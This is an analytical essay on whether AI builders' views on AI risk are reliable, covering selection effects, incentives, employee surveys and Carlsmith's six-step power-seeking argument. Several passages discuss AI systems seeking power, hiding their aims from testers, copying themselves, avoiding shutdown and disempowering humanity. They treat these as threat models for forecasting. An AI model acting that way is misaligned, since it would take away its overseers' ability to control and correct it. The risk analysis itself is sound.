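The organisers would need 100 independent questions. Questions that close in the same year are not independent, since one unexpectedly good model can decide dozens of them at once. A group that always expects fast progress would win every year in which progress was fast, so the organisers would also need some years in which progress slowed. They should also include a simple trend line among the competitors, because if company staff can't beat it, people could use the trend line instead of their forecasts.

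Secrecy is another obstacle. A participant in the Persuasion Tournament told Steinhardt that they had skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Another reader objected that a forecasting contest should welcome inside information, and a third replied that employees who have promised to keep a secret must not reveal it through their forecasts. If the best-informed people stay out, the scores will understate what insiders know. Companies could avoid this by giving their staff's forecasts to an outside body, which would publish them only after the models came out.

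The next Persuasion Tournament questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and domain experts gave it 9%.

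## Who becomes an AI builder, and how does that shape what the field believes?

The experts and superforecasters in the Persuasion Tournament may have disagreed about AI before any of them made a forecast. Of the domain experts, 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that uses evidence to try to do the most good, and many of its followers consider AI one of the most neglected dangers. If worried people choose to become AI experts, those experts will be more worried than other people even if they have learned nothing about the danger from their work. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when people join or stay in a group partly because of views they already hold.

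### A thousand graduates

Suppose that half of 1,000 able graduates think AI poses a serious risk, and that 10% of the worried ones and 30% of the unworried ones become builders. Then 50 of the 200 builders, or 25%, are worried, although nobody has learned anything from the work. Of the 800 graduates who do something else, 450, or 56%, are worried. A journalist who compared the two groups might conclude that people who understand AI fear it less. Interviewing ten times as many builders would not correct this mistake, because about 25% of them would still be worried.

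Now suppose the work does teach something. One builder in five finds out whether AI is really dangerous and adopts the correct view, while the others keep the view they came with. The last two columns give the likelihood ratio of one builder's opinion:

| Who became a builder | Worried if AI is dangerous | Worried if AI is safe | Ratio for a worried builder | Ratio for an unworried builder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
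| People entered regardless of their views | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Worried people mostly stayed away | 40% | 20% | 2 | 1.33 |
| Worried people mostly stayed away, and nobody learned anything | 25% | 25% | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, 80% of builders are unworried if AI is safe and 60% if it is dangerous, so the ratio for an unworried builder is 80/60, or 1.33. Selection lowered this ratio from 1.5 because more of the unworried builders were already unworried when they entered the field. The ratio for a worried builder rose to 40/20, or 2, because fewer builders started out worried. A listener should therefore give less weight to the opinion that selection favours and more to the opposite one.

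Who leaves the field affects what it believes, just as who enters does. If 25% of builders are worried, and each year 10% of the worried and 5% of the unworried leave without being replaced, the worried share falls to about 20% in five years without anyone changing their mind.

Selection matters less for beliefs that builders can test in their work. A new employee who thinks that larger models will do no better than small ones will probably find out within months. But someone who arrives believing that AI will never escape human control can work for decades without seeing a result that tests that belief.

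### Believers, leavers and the already worried

Frontier companies attract people who expect AI to matter. Interviewees told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" join these companies, and anyone who considers language models a dead end has little reason to spend a career training them. But people can expect AI to be powerful and also fear it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Most of the early staff came from the AI safety community. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and people familiar with the company told Nolan that it has sometimes struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture.

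The example of the graduates is too simple for Anthropic, because worry about AI was a reason to join. But many who joined presumably also believed that careful people should build powerful AI rather than leave it to others. People who reject this belief tend to stay away, and some who lose it resign. Coxon, who had resigned in September, joined more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Few people who think that would work there. So even if every employee believed the company's work was justified, this would be weak evidence that it is.

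OpenAI has also lost worried staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in spring 2024, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the employees working on long-term risks had gone. People resign for many reasons, but a survey of the remaining staff would miss the views of those who left. If safety staff now followed Bengio's advice to quit, surveys of frontier companies would show less worry even though AI was no safer.

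In safety research, selection works the other way. People who think the danger is imaginary rarely spend years studying it, so the few safety researchers in Field's survey were probably more worried than their colleagues before they began that work. Because of this selection, their alarm deserves less weight, just as an unworried engineer's calm does.

Forecasting may have lost some of its worried members too. A superforecaster who comes to believe that AI could kill everyone has a good reason to stop forecasting and start working on AI. Nobody has measured how often this happens, but it would have to happen a lot to explain why the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction risk was 0.4% and the AI experts' was 3%. If the ten most worried members of a group of 100 leave, the median usually changes little, because it moves only from between the 50th and 51st lowest estimates to between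 the 45th and 46th.

Surveys add another stage of selection, because people choose whether to reply. Suppose 20% of the worried builders in the example answer a survey and 10% of the unworried ones do. Then 10 worried and 15 unworried people reply, so 40% of respondents are worried, compared with 25% of all builders. Comparing public profiles, as Grace and colleagues did, is a sensible way to check for this bias, but a profile rarely shows how worried its owner is.

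### Do philosophers of religion know best about God?

Philosophers have long argued about a similar problem in a subject where nobody can check the answer. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, 16% of the 1,803 respondents accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 69% of the 101 who specialised in the philosophy of religion. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* gives a later figure of 69.5% and argues that these specialists, who have studied the arguments most deeply, are the relevant experts.

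The 2009 figures also show how strong selection could be. About 24% of the theists (70 of 295) specialised in the philosophy of religion, compared with less than 2% of the atheists (20 of 1,257). Theists were about 15 times as likely to be specialists, whereas the unworried graduates in the example were only three times as likely as the worried ones to become builders. *Interesting Discussion of the Results of Helen de Cruz's Recent Survey* (2012) describes a debate about whether others should defer to the specialists. The main argument against deferring was that believers choose the subject and then judge its arguments in a way that favours what they already believe.

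The philosopher Helen De Cruz asked about 800 people, mostly philosophers and graduate students, to rate arguments for and against the existence of God. At first she thought her results showed mainly confirmation bias, since theists gave higher ratings to arguments for theism and atheists to arguments against it. A more detailed analysis persuaded her that specialising in the philosophy of religion also affected how people rated many of the arguments, as she explained in a passage quoted in First Things' *Arguments for Believers* (2012).

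This difference may mean that specialists learn something from their studies. But theists who specialise may also have differed from other theists from the start, for example by holding their beliefs more firmly. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations by questioning people only once, which is how nearly all surveys of AI builders have been done.

### Anthropic's staff and the American public

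In a survey by Anthropic, staff expected more of AI by 2030 than the US public did, though the two groups largely agreed about what it could already do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

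*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of the full study, describes its methods. In August 2026, Anthropic polled 1,334 employees from all departments, so the results cover salespeople and lawyers as well as builders. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel and weighted their answers to match the adult population. Half of these adults answered questions about 2030 and half about 2027. Between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the analysis excluded those answers. Staff could not choose "don't know" but could skip questions.

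Non-response probably does not explain the gap. If Anthropic had 5,000 employees at the time, about 27% of them took part, and 91% of those expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. For the figure among all staff to be 39%, only about 20% of the others could have expected one, which is hard to believe. Anthropic's staff also differ from the public in education, age and occupation, which is a more serious problem. A fairer comparison would be with similar people at companies that do not build AI.

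Selection, daily exposure to progress and financial interest could each explain why Anthropic's staff expect so much. They lead to different predictions about when a person's expectations should change:

| Explanation | On joining the company | While working there | After leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Already higher than those of similar people elsewhere | Little change | Little change |
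| Daily exposure | About the same as those of similar people | Rise, most among people who see the most progress | Stay high at first, then go out of date |
| Financial interest | About the same, until the person receives shares | Rise with the value of the shares | Fall once the person has sold the shares |

The agreement about present AI counts against the idea that Anthropic's staff simply exaggerate everything AI does, but all three explanations allow people to agree about the present and disagree about 2030. People may join because they expect fast progress, staff may have watched successive models improve, and the value of their shares depends on the future.

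The researchers favour exposure to AI as the explanation, because in both groups the people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. They infer that staff and the public differ in their experience of AI rather than in their theories of the labour market. Among Americans who use AI at work, 26% thought it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. These are people's own estimates, though, and the developers in METR's first trial were wrong about how much time AI had saved them. People who joined because they believed in AI may also overestimate how much time it saves.

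Anthropic's staff see a great deal of AI. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. They also followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as people adopted new AI tools. Following the same people avoids the problem that enthusiastic adopters may have been more productive to begin with. Tracking employees' beliefs in the same way as they gain experience would help to separate the effect of working with AI from the effect of who joins the company.

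When Morning Consult repeated its poll in September, 44% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, up from 39% a month earlier. Expectations can evidently rise among people without jobs or employee shares at Anthropic, though five points is only about a tenth of the gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 73% of AI experts, but only 23% of the American public, were positive about AI's effect on jobs. These experts do not all work at one company, so Anthropic's shares cannot fully explain why people who work on AI are optimistic. But AI experts everywhere benefit from demand for their skills, and they too chose their field.

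The survey also shows that people may not have thought through what their expectations imply. When the researchers put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median implied growth rate for the American economy in 2030 was 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public. When Tetlock and his co-authors asked AI company employees directly, the employees expected about 2.5%. The two surveys asked different people, and the model may be wrong, but the gap between 17.1% and 2.5% is so large that it is risky to treat either figure as the settled opinion of insiders.

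### What do companies gain from hope and fear?

Besides the selection that determines who belongs to a group, incentives can change what its members say or let themselves believe. An engineer who joined Anthropic with no opinion about AI risk could gain a strong interest in one answer after receiving shares. According to Nolan, the stock market valued the company at about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026. An employee who owned 0.001% of it would have held shares worth about $17.6 million.

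Some critics, including Jordan, think AI companies gain by exaggerating. Investors will pay more for a company whose product may soon do most office work, and a product that could threaten humanity sounds powerful. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That warning reveals little about what its directors expect, because companies usually list every serious risk in a prospectus, partly to avoid being sued by investors for hiding one.

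Other critics think companies gain by playing down danger, because fear leads to laws, lawsuits and delays. In 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the most powerful models. Kokotajlo and another former employee, William Saunders, wrote to the bill's sponsor that the company's complaints "do not seem in good faith", Fortune reported. Opposing the bill would have been odd if OpenAI had mainly wanted to frighten the public and politicians. Anthropic had similar commercial interests, but after the sponsor amended the bill, it wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. So a company's financial interests do not fully determine what it says.

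These criticisms can both be right because they apply to different claims. A shareholder gains if people expect powerful AI soon and loses if they fear it enough to restrict it. A listener should be most cautious when a shareholder predicts rapid progress or says that the risks are under control. A warning that the shareholder's own company should stop is harder to explain by financial interest. A company can still benefit from a milder warning that AI is dangerous in general but that the company itself is careful. Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants AI companies to compete on safety.

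When people speak against their own interests, their statements are stronger evidence of what they believe. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected refusing to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later said it would not take vested shares from former employees. His refusal shows that he was sincere, but not that he was right about AI.

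Almost anyone's opinion about AI could have a selfish explanation. A safety researcher's job depends on people taking AI's dangers seriously, and an academic who cannot afford to train large models may welcome evidence that scaling has failed. Finding an incentive is therefore not enough to show that it shaped someone's view, which should also change when the incentive does.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

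Employees also risk losing their jobs. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. After they published a letter, OpenAI wrote that a thorough investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out, and said its work required a high degree of trust. OpenAI did not give details of what they had done.

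The researchers give a different account. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR when METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face. He wrote that OpenAI had dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni thought OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that they followed the working norms of the time. They also write that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They fear that their former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts.

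Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts whether the researchers broke a clear rule. But even if OpenAI is right, the dismissals could make its other employees' silence less reassuring. Suppose there is a 50% chance that staff would warn the public if there was a serious safety problem, and a 5% chance that they would raise a false alarm if there was none. Silence would then be 1.9 times as likely without a problem as with one (95% against 50%). If fear of dismissal cut the chances of a warning to 10% and 1%, silence would be only 1.1 times as likely without a problem (99% against 90%), and would hardly be reassuring.

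Fear may not have had such a large effect. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, so at least before the dismissals, many were willing to take a public position.

The researchers' careers also illustrate selection. They write that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else", which is probably true of some risks, because these people study models before release. But all three had worked on AI safety or policy before their most recent jobs at OpenAI. Balesni, for example, had been a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour. Their specific findings about OpenAI's models are evidence of what they learned there, but their general concern about AI may have brought them to the company.

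### Asking people before they choose

The best way to separate learning from selection would be to record people's views before they enter the field. Researchers could survey several thousand computer science students in their final year, then ask them the same questions every year, whatever jobs they took. Suppose that 25% of the future builders and 56% of the others are worried at first, as in the example, and that 35% and 61% are worried five years later. The students' original views explain the gap at the start. News that reached everybody may explain the 5-point rise among the others and half of the 10-point rise among builders. The other 5 points among builders could come from the work, or from the colleagues and incentives that come with it.

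Such a study would have to keep track of people who change jobs or lose interest. Shorter surveys do this well. In the summer of 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center reinterviewed 1,241 (93%) of the 1,330 US adults from the previous round of its survey. Following students for ten years would be harder, particularly if those who joined frontier companies were unwilling to discuss their work.

Researchers could learn more quickly by studying people who move between universities and frontier companies. They would need to ask about people's views before the move, because someone may resign after becoming worried or join after becoming optimistic. If people who leave a company keep their expectations while they hold its shares and lower them soon after selling, financial interest is the more likely explanation. But people who stop believing in a company are also more likely to sell its shares,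 which weakens this comparison.

Random selection would avoid that difficulty. A frontier company with 200 equally qualified applicants for 100 training places could choose by lottery and compare the views of both groups a year later. Any difference beyond chance would come from being in the company, though not necessarily from learning about AI. To isolate the effect of using advanced AI, a company could give randomly chosen outsiders several months with its unreleased models and agents, but no shares or job. If their forecasts moved close to those of its staff, daily experience would explain much of the gap between staff and outsiders.

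Interviews would be an easier way to begin. In *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, De Cruz (2018) asked academic philosophers of religion how factors such as upbringing and education had influenced their work. People don't always remember accurately why they changed their minds, but anyone listening to an AI builder can ask the same sort of question.

In 2023 Hinton said he no longer thought that AI more intelligent than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. Bengio now repeats warnings about AI that he used to minimise. Both became worried decades after they started building AI, so selection into the profession cannot explain their worry. But journalists are more likely to interview a famous scientist who has changed sides than one who has not, so a few well-known converts are a poor guide to how often AI work changes people's minds.

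## Which parts of the AI risk question can engineering knowledge answer?

Even a builder with no shares and no earlier opinions about AI would know only some of what is needed to forecast its future. In *AI Timelines* (2021), Holden Karnofsky argued that forecasting is "a distinct activity" from building the best systems. Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He objected to relying exclusively on AI researchers to say when transformative AI might come, and compared this to relying on solar or oil companies to forecast climate change, though he granted that such companies have part of the picture.

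To show what the rest of the picture contains, he listed smaller questions behind his own forecast and the fields that each one draws on:

| Question | Fields |
|---|---|
| Is AI becoming more impressive over time? | AI, history of AI |
| How do AI models compare with animal and human brains? | AI, neuroscience |
| How do AI's abilities compare with those of animals? | AI, ethology (the study of animal behaviour) |
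| What would it cost to train a large system for a difficult task? | AI, curve-fitting |
| What should people expect if they know only how long, and with what resources, researchers have tried? | Philosophy, probability |
| How likely is explosive economic growth this century? | Growth economics, economic history |
| How much hype has there been about AI in the past? | History |

AI appears in four of the seven rows, but never alone. Karnofsky concluded that no job or credential makes someone an expert on when transformative AI will arrive. He thought it was more like predicting who will win an election than like political science. Open Philanthropy had commissioned reports on several of these questions and chose different reviewers for each, for example machine learning researchers for the one on training costs and economists for the one on growth. In *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky’s AI timelines*,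 Simon and Vasco found records of 23 conversations with specialists, in fields from physics to neurosurgery, behind the report on the brain's computing power.

Engineers have information about AI risk that no economist or philosopher could supply, because nobody can work out from general principles how a new AI model will behave. People have to train the model and examine it, and the frontier companies have the most capable ones. The comparison with energy companies leaves this out, since physicists can work out what carbon dioxide does to the atmosphere without an oil company's help. When METR wanted to know how fast Anthropic's models were improving, it had to work inside the company for eleven weeks.

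Builders can say what a training run costs, but that may still leave the answer very uncertain because they can't say how large a run transformative AI would require. In her 2020 report on training costs, Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers could afford to train a model as big as a human brain on the hardest tasks people do. According to Simon and Vasco, her best guess was an 18% chance of transformative AI by 2036, but she thought anything from about 2% to 45% could be defensible.

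### Six steps to a catastrophe

Karnofsky divided up the question of when powerful AI will come. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, did the same for the question of whether it will be disastrous. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who also worked at Open Philanthropy, set out six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The short names in this table are added for convenience:

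| Step | Premise | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | By 2070, people will be able to build, at an affordable cost, AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what it would gain from power | 65% |
| Incentives | There will be strong incentives to build and use such systems | 80% |
| Alignment | It will be much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% |
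| Harmful power-seeking | Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| Disempowerment | This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| Catastrophe | The loss of power will destroy humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplying the six gives the chance that all of them are true:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

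Carlsmith therefore put the risk at about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He warned readers not to put much weight on the numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the resulting estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

### Who knows what about each step?

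Builders know most about feasibility. They can say what current methods achieve, what they cost and how fast both are changing. Economists can estimate how long investors will keep paying. Nobody knows whether current methods will produce the planning and understanding of power that Carlsmith's premise requires, or how long it would take to find other methods if they don't. But 2070 is 44 years away, which leaves time for several attempts to fail.

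As Carlsmith uses the word, there is an "incentive" to make flammable tables if people want tables and the cheapest ones to make are flammable, even though everyone would prefer safe ones. His main reason for doubt was that collections of specialised programs might do most of the work without any of them planning or understanding much. An engineer can test whether an agent that plans does a job better than such a collection. An economist knows more about what customers will pay for and how competition affects companies. Companies now sell agents that work for hours on their own, which answers part of the question. Nobody yet knows whether buyers will want systems that pursue plans over months or years, or whether the law will allow them.

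Engineers have the most to add on alignment, because only people who can train models can do the experiments. Carlsmith expected it to be very difficult to make a powerful system that would never seek power in unintended ways, since developers select systems by their behaviour rather than controlling their objectives directly. He also thought training hard against any visible power-seeking might help a lot. Security specialists can help search for the rare inputs on which a system fails. But engineering knowledge cannot settle all of Carlsmith's premise, because it compares a safe system with one that merely looks attractive to use, and whether a company would release a system whose safety is in doubt depends on its managers, rivals and regulators. Nobody knows how often a capable system would hide its aims from its testers.

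To judge whether AI could do a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, a forecaster needs to know how well banks, power grids and armies can defend themselves, which is a question for security specialists. Political scientists know more than engineers about whether governments will cooperate after a first accident. Carlsmith was pessimistic about that, citing climate change. He also expected a good number of warning shots, smaller failures that would give people a chance to respond, but nobody knows how many there will be before a disaster on this scale. Engineers can explain what a failure reveals about the system that caused it, though LeCun and Bengio, who both have the necessary knowledge, drew different lessons from the attack on Hugging Face.

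If such a disaster happened, people would presumably fight back. An engineer could estimate how quickly the systems could copy or improve themselves, and so how long people would have to respond. Military planners and historians know more about how societies hold out against a stronger opponent. None of them has studied an opponent more intelligent than people, so no discipline has much direct evidence about disempowerment.

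Whether humans losing power to AI would be a catastrophe is mostly a question for philosophers, and an engineer's opinion on it is worth no more than anyone else's. Carlsmith thought that sharing power with AI systems, especially conscious and cooperative ones, might turn out to be right, but that people should choose it rather than have it forced on them. He added that "we have very little idea" how to identify which systems deserve moral concern.

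### How far each answer moves the total

Because the probabilities multiply, a listener can calculate how much a builder's testimony about one step should change the final figure:

| Change to Carlsmith's figures | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Feasibility rises from 65% to 95% | 7.5% |
| Alignment premise falls from 40% to 20% | 2.6% |
| Feasibility and the alignment premise both become certain | 20% |
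| Disempowerment falls from 40% to 5% | 0.6% |

Builders have their best evidence about feasibility, but that step has little room left to move the total. Even complete certainty about it would raise the risk only to 7.9%. (So Carlsmith's revision to more than 10% must also reflect greater worry about some other step, or about dangers outside the six.)

Settling the alignment premise could change the estimate more, especially downwards. A builder who proved it true would multiply the total by 2.5, to about 13%, while one who proved it false by finding an easy way to make powerful systems safe would bring the risk from this route to zero. Knowledge about alignment is therefore the most useful thing builders could contribute, but they have no theory that predicts how future systems will behave. Even if engineers proved both feasibility and the alignment premise, the risk could still be anywhere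 from 0% to 100%, depending on four steps about which they know much less.

### Twelve reviewers and a group of superforecasters

Open Philanthropy asked other people to review Carlsmith's report, and most gave their own probabilities. The lowest overall estimate was 0.00002%, by the philosopher David Thorstad, and the highest was more than 77%, by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about AI. Good Judgment, a company that organises superforecasters, also had a group of them go through the premises and collected their final answers in May 2023.

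The next table compares Carlsmith and the superforecasters with three of the reviewers: Neel Nanda, an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team, and the philosopher David Wallace.

| Step | Carlsmith | Super-forecasters | Nanda | Software engineer | Wallace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 80% | 65% | 90% | 10% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Alignment | 40% | 58% | 70% | 80% | 30% |
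| Harmful power-seeking | 65% | 25% | 63% | 10% | 95% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 64% | 90% | 75% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 70% | No answer |
| Overall | 5% | 1% | 9% | 2% | 2% |

The software engineer and Wallace both put the risk at 2%, but for almost opposite reasons. The engineer thought people would be able to build the systems and would struggle to align them, but that warning shots would let people prevent the worst failures. Wallace doubted that anyone would build such systems by 2070, but thought they would almost certainly do enormous damage if they were built and the earlier premises held.

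A listener could instead take from each person only what that person is likely to know. Using the engineer's figures for feasibility and alignment, and Carlsmith's for the rest, gives

0.90 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.14

That is seven times the engineer's own estimate. Carlsmith's figures for the other steps may be no better than the engineer's, but the calculation shows how much a builder's low risk estimate can depend on judgments about society. In a more extreme case, an anonymous reviewer, an academic computer scientist, was more than 99% sure that the systems would be feasible but put the overall risk below 0.001%, mainly because disempowerment seemed so unlikely.

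The superforecasters' answers can be divided in the same way. Their figures for the first four steps imply about a 10% chance that power-seeking AI will cause a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, and Carlsmith's imply about 14%. They disagree much more about whether such damage would lead to an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the chance at 38%, while the superforecasters' figures imply 2%. Better knowledge of how to train networks would do little to settle this disagreement. Carlsmith did not move his estimates far towards theirs, partly because their track record is on shorter-term questions. He also considered the last premise largely a matter of ethics, and saw less reason to defer to forecasters on that.

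Twenty-one superforecasters made the first, independent set of forecasts, and Good Judgment classed 10 of them as AI experts. The experts' median for feasibility was 75%, compared with 60% for the other 11, but their median for harmful power-seeking was 13.5%, compared with 40%. Knowing more about AI may make people more confident both that powerful systems are possible and that developers will keep them in check. But the groups were small, so the differences could also be due to chance, and the experts' overall estimates ranged from 0% to 15%.

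### What can go wrong with multiplying

The sums above treat each step as if a listener could change it and leave the others alone. In reality they depend on one another. If powerful AI arrives soon, researchers will have had less time to learn how to align it. Suppose a listener gives the alignment premise a 60% chance if the systems come before 2040 and a 20% chance if they come later, and at first thinks both equally likely. The average is Carlsmith's 40%. Builders then persuade the listener that feasibility by 2070 is 95% likely and that the systems, if they come, will come before 2040. The total becomes

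0.95 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.11

This is well above the 7.5% from changing feasibility alone, so builders' knowledge of timelines can matter more than the simple multiplication suggests.

Long chains of premises can also make a conclusion look less likely than it is. Many people hesitate to call anything more than 90% certain. Someone with that habit would give a six-step argument at most a 53% chance (0.9⁶), however good the evidence. Forecasters may also judge later premises without fully assuming that the earlier ones have come true. For example, if a huge disaster has already struck, the world's defences must be worse than they now seem.

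Some of the people who answered show signs of this. Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, gave six figures that multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, but their direct answer was 1%. Part of the superforecasters' gap may arise because the product of a group's medians need not equal the median of its members' products.

Carlsmith knew about these problems and tried a version with three steps, which gave almost the same result (65% × 35% × 20% ≈ 4.6%). He admitted that this was a weak check because he was used to thinking in six steps. He also noted that a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false, for instance if someone built a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity. His 5% is therefore a lower bound, and he would have raised it by a percentage point or two. But he defended the method, arguing that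 a short argument can hide how many things have to happen.

A more basic objection is that the choice of steps favours one answer. Carlsmith listed things that must go wrong. Someone could just as well list things that must go right: researchers must find a way to align powerful systems, every leading company must use it, and governments must stop anyone who refuses. If each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance of coming through safely is 51% (0.8³) and the risk is 49%. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, praised the report as clear and well reasoned but thought 5% "much too low". He believed that survival, rather than catastrophe, needed many things to happen together. Engineering can't show which list describes the world better.

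The choice of steps also affects how relevant engineers appear. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) covers much the same argument as Carlsmith's six premises but includes a separate claim that some AI systems will know what they are and whether they are in training or in use. Engineers can test that claim directly, and Anthropic found signs of such awareness when it examined Claude Opus 4.6. Carlsmith has no separate step for it, so his readers could easily miss a question that builders are well placed to answer.

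### Eight weeks of argument

If engineering evidence could settle the question of AI risk, people who disagree about it should be able to name experiments that would bring them closer to agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a group to try in April and May 2023, after the Persuasion Tournament had failed to bring the views of experts and superforecasters closer. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, worked with eleven "concerned" participants, a mix of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant 31.

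The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the other group's rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The study defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap, because each side could summarise the other's best arguments well. Technical evidence contributed little even to the small convergence. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously.

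The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for questions whose answers would be known by 2030, and turned the best into forecasts. Each person estimated how likely an event was and how worried they would be if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues could then calculate how far apart a sceptic and a concerned participant should expect to be once they knew the answer.

One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. For the typical pair, the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

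Progress in AI's abilities mattered even less. Learning whether AI could do certain programming tasks or solve new mathematical problems by 2030 would hardly change the concerned group's estimates of the danger, and would not change the median sceptic's. The answers to two questions about economic growth and AI-written articles and apps would not change the median member's estimate in either group. So builders can have excellent evidence for correct predictions about next year's models without giving either side a reason to change its estimate of the danger.

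Evidence of dangerous behaviour could change sceptics' minds a good deal, but they do not expect to see it. The median sceptic gave METR's alarming result only a 1% chance, but if it did happen, that sceptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. The figure of 1.2 points is an average over what people expected to happen, so it is small partly because the sceptics were so confident. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of raising that estimate to 1% or above, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

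Several weak pieces of evidence might also add up. If 20 unrelated questions each closed 5% of the remaining gap, about 36% of the original gap would be left (0.95²⁰). That is optimistic, because most questions in the study were less useful than METR's and many would depend on the same events. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask people how they would respond to several surprises at once, and they gave participants only about ten minutes for most forecasts. A better set of questions might also exist.

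The two sides were much closer about the very long run. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad within the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. They mainly disagreed about speed. The median date they gave for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

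Some of the reasons for that difference are technical, such as how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction. Non-technical reasons include how hard it is to kill everyone and how well society will respond to danger. The groups also started from different pictures of history. The sceptics expected the world to keep changing slowly, while the concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Builders have no special knowledge of which picture is the better guide.

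Each group said it would learn a lot if people it trusted changed their minds. The sceptics trusted other superforecasters, and the concerned group trusted five alignment researchers, including Nanda. If at least three of those five halved their estimates by 2030, the concerned group's median estimate would fall to 6%, but the sceptics' would not change. Even if experts agreed by 2030 on an alignment solution that should work in principle, the sceptics' median would stay at 0.1%, while the concerned group's would drop to 2%.
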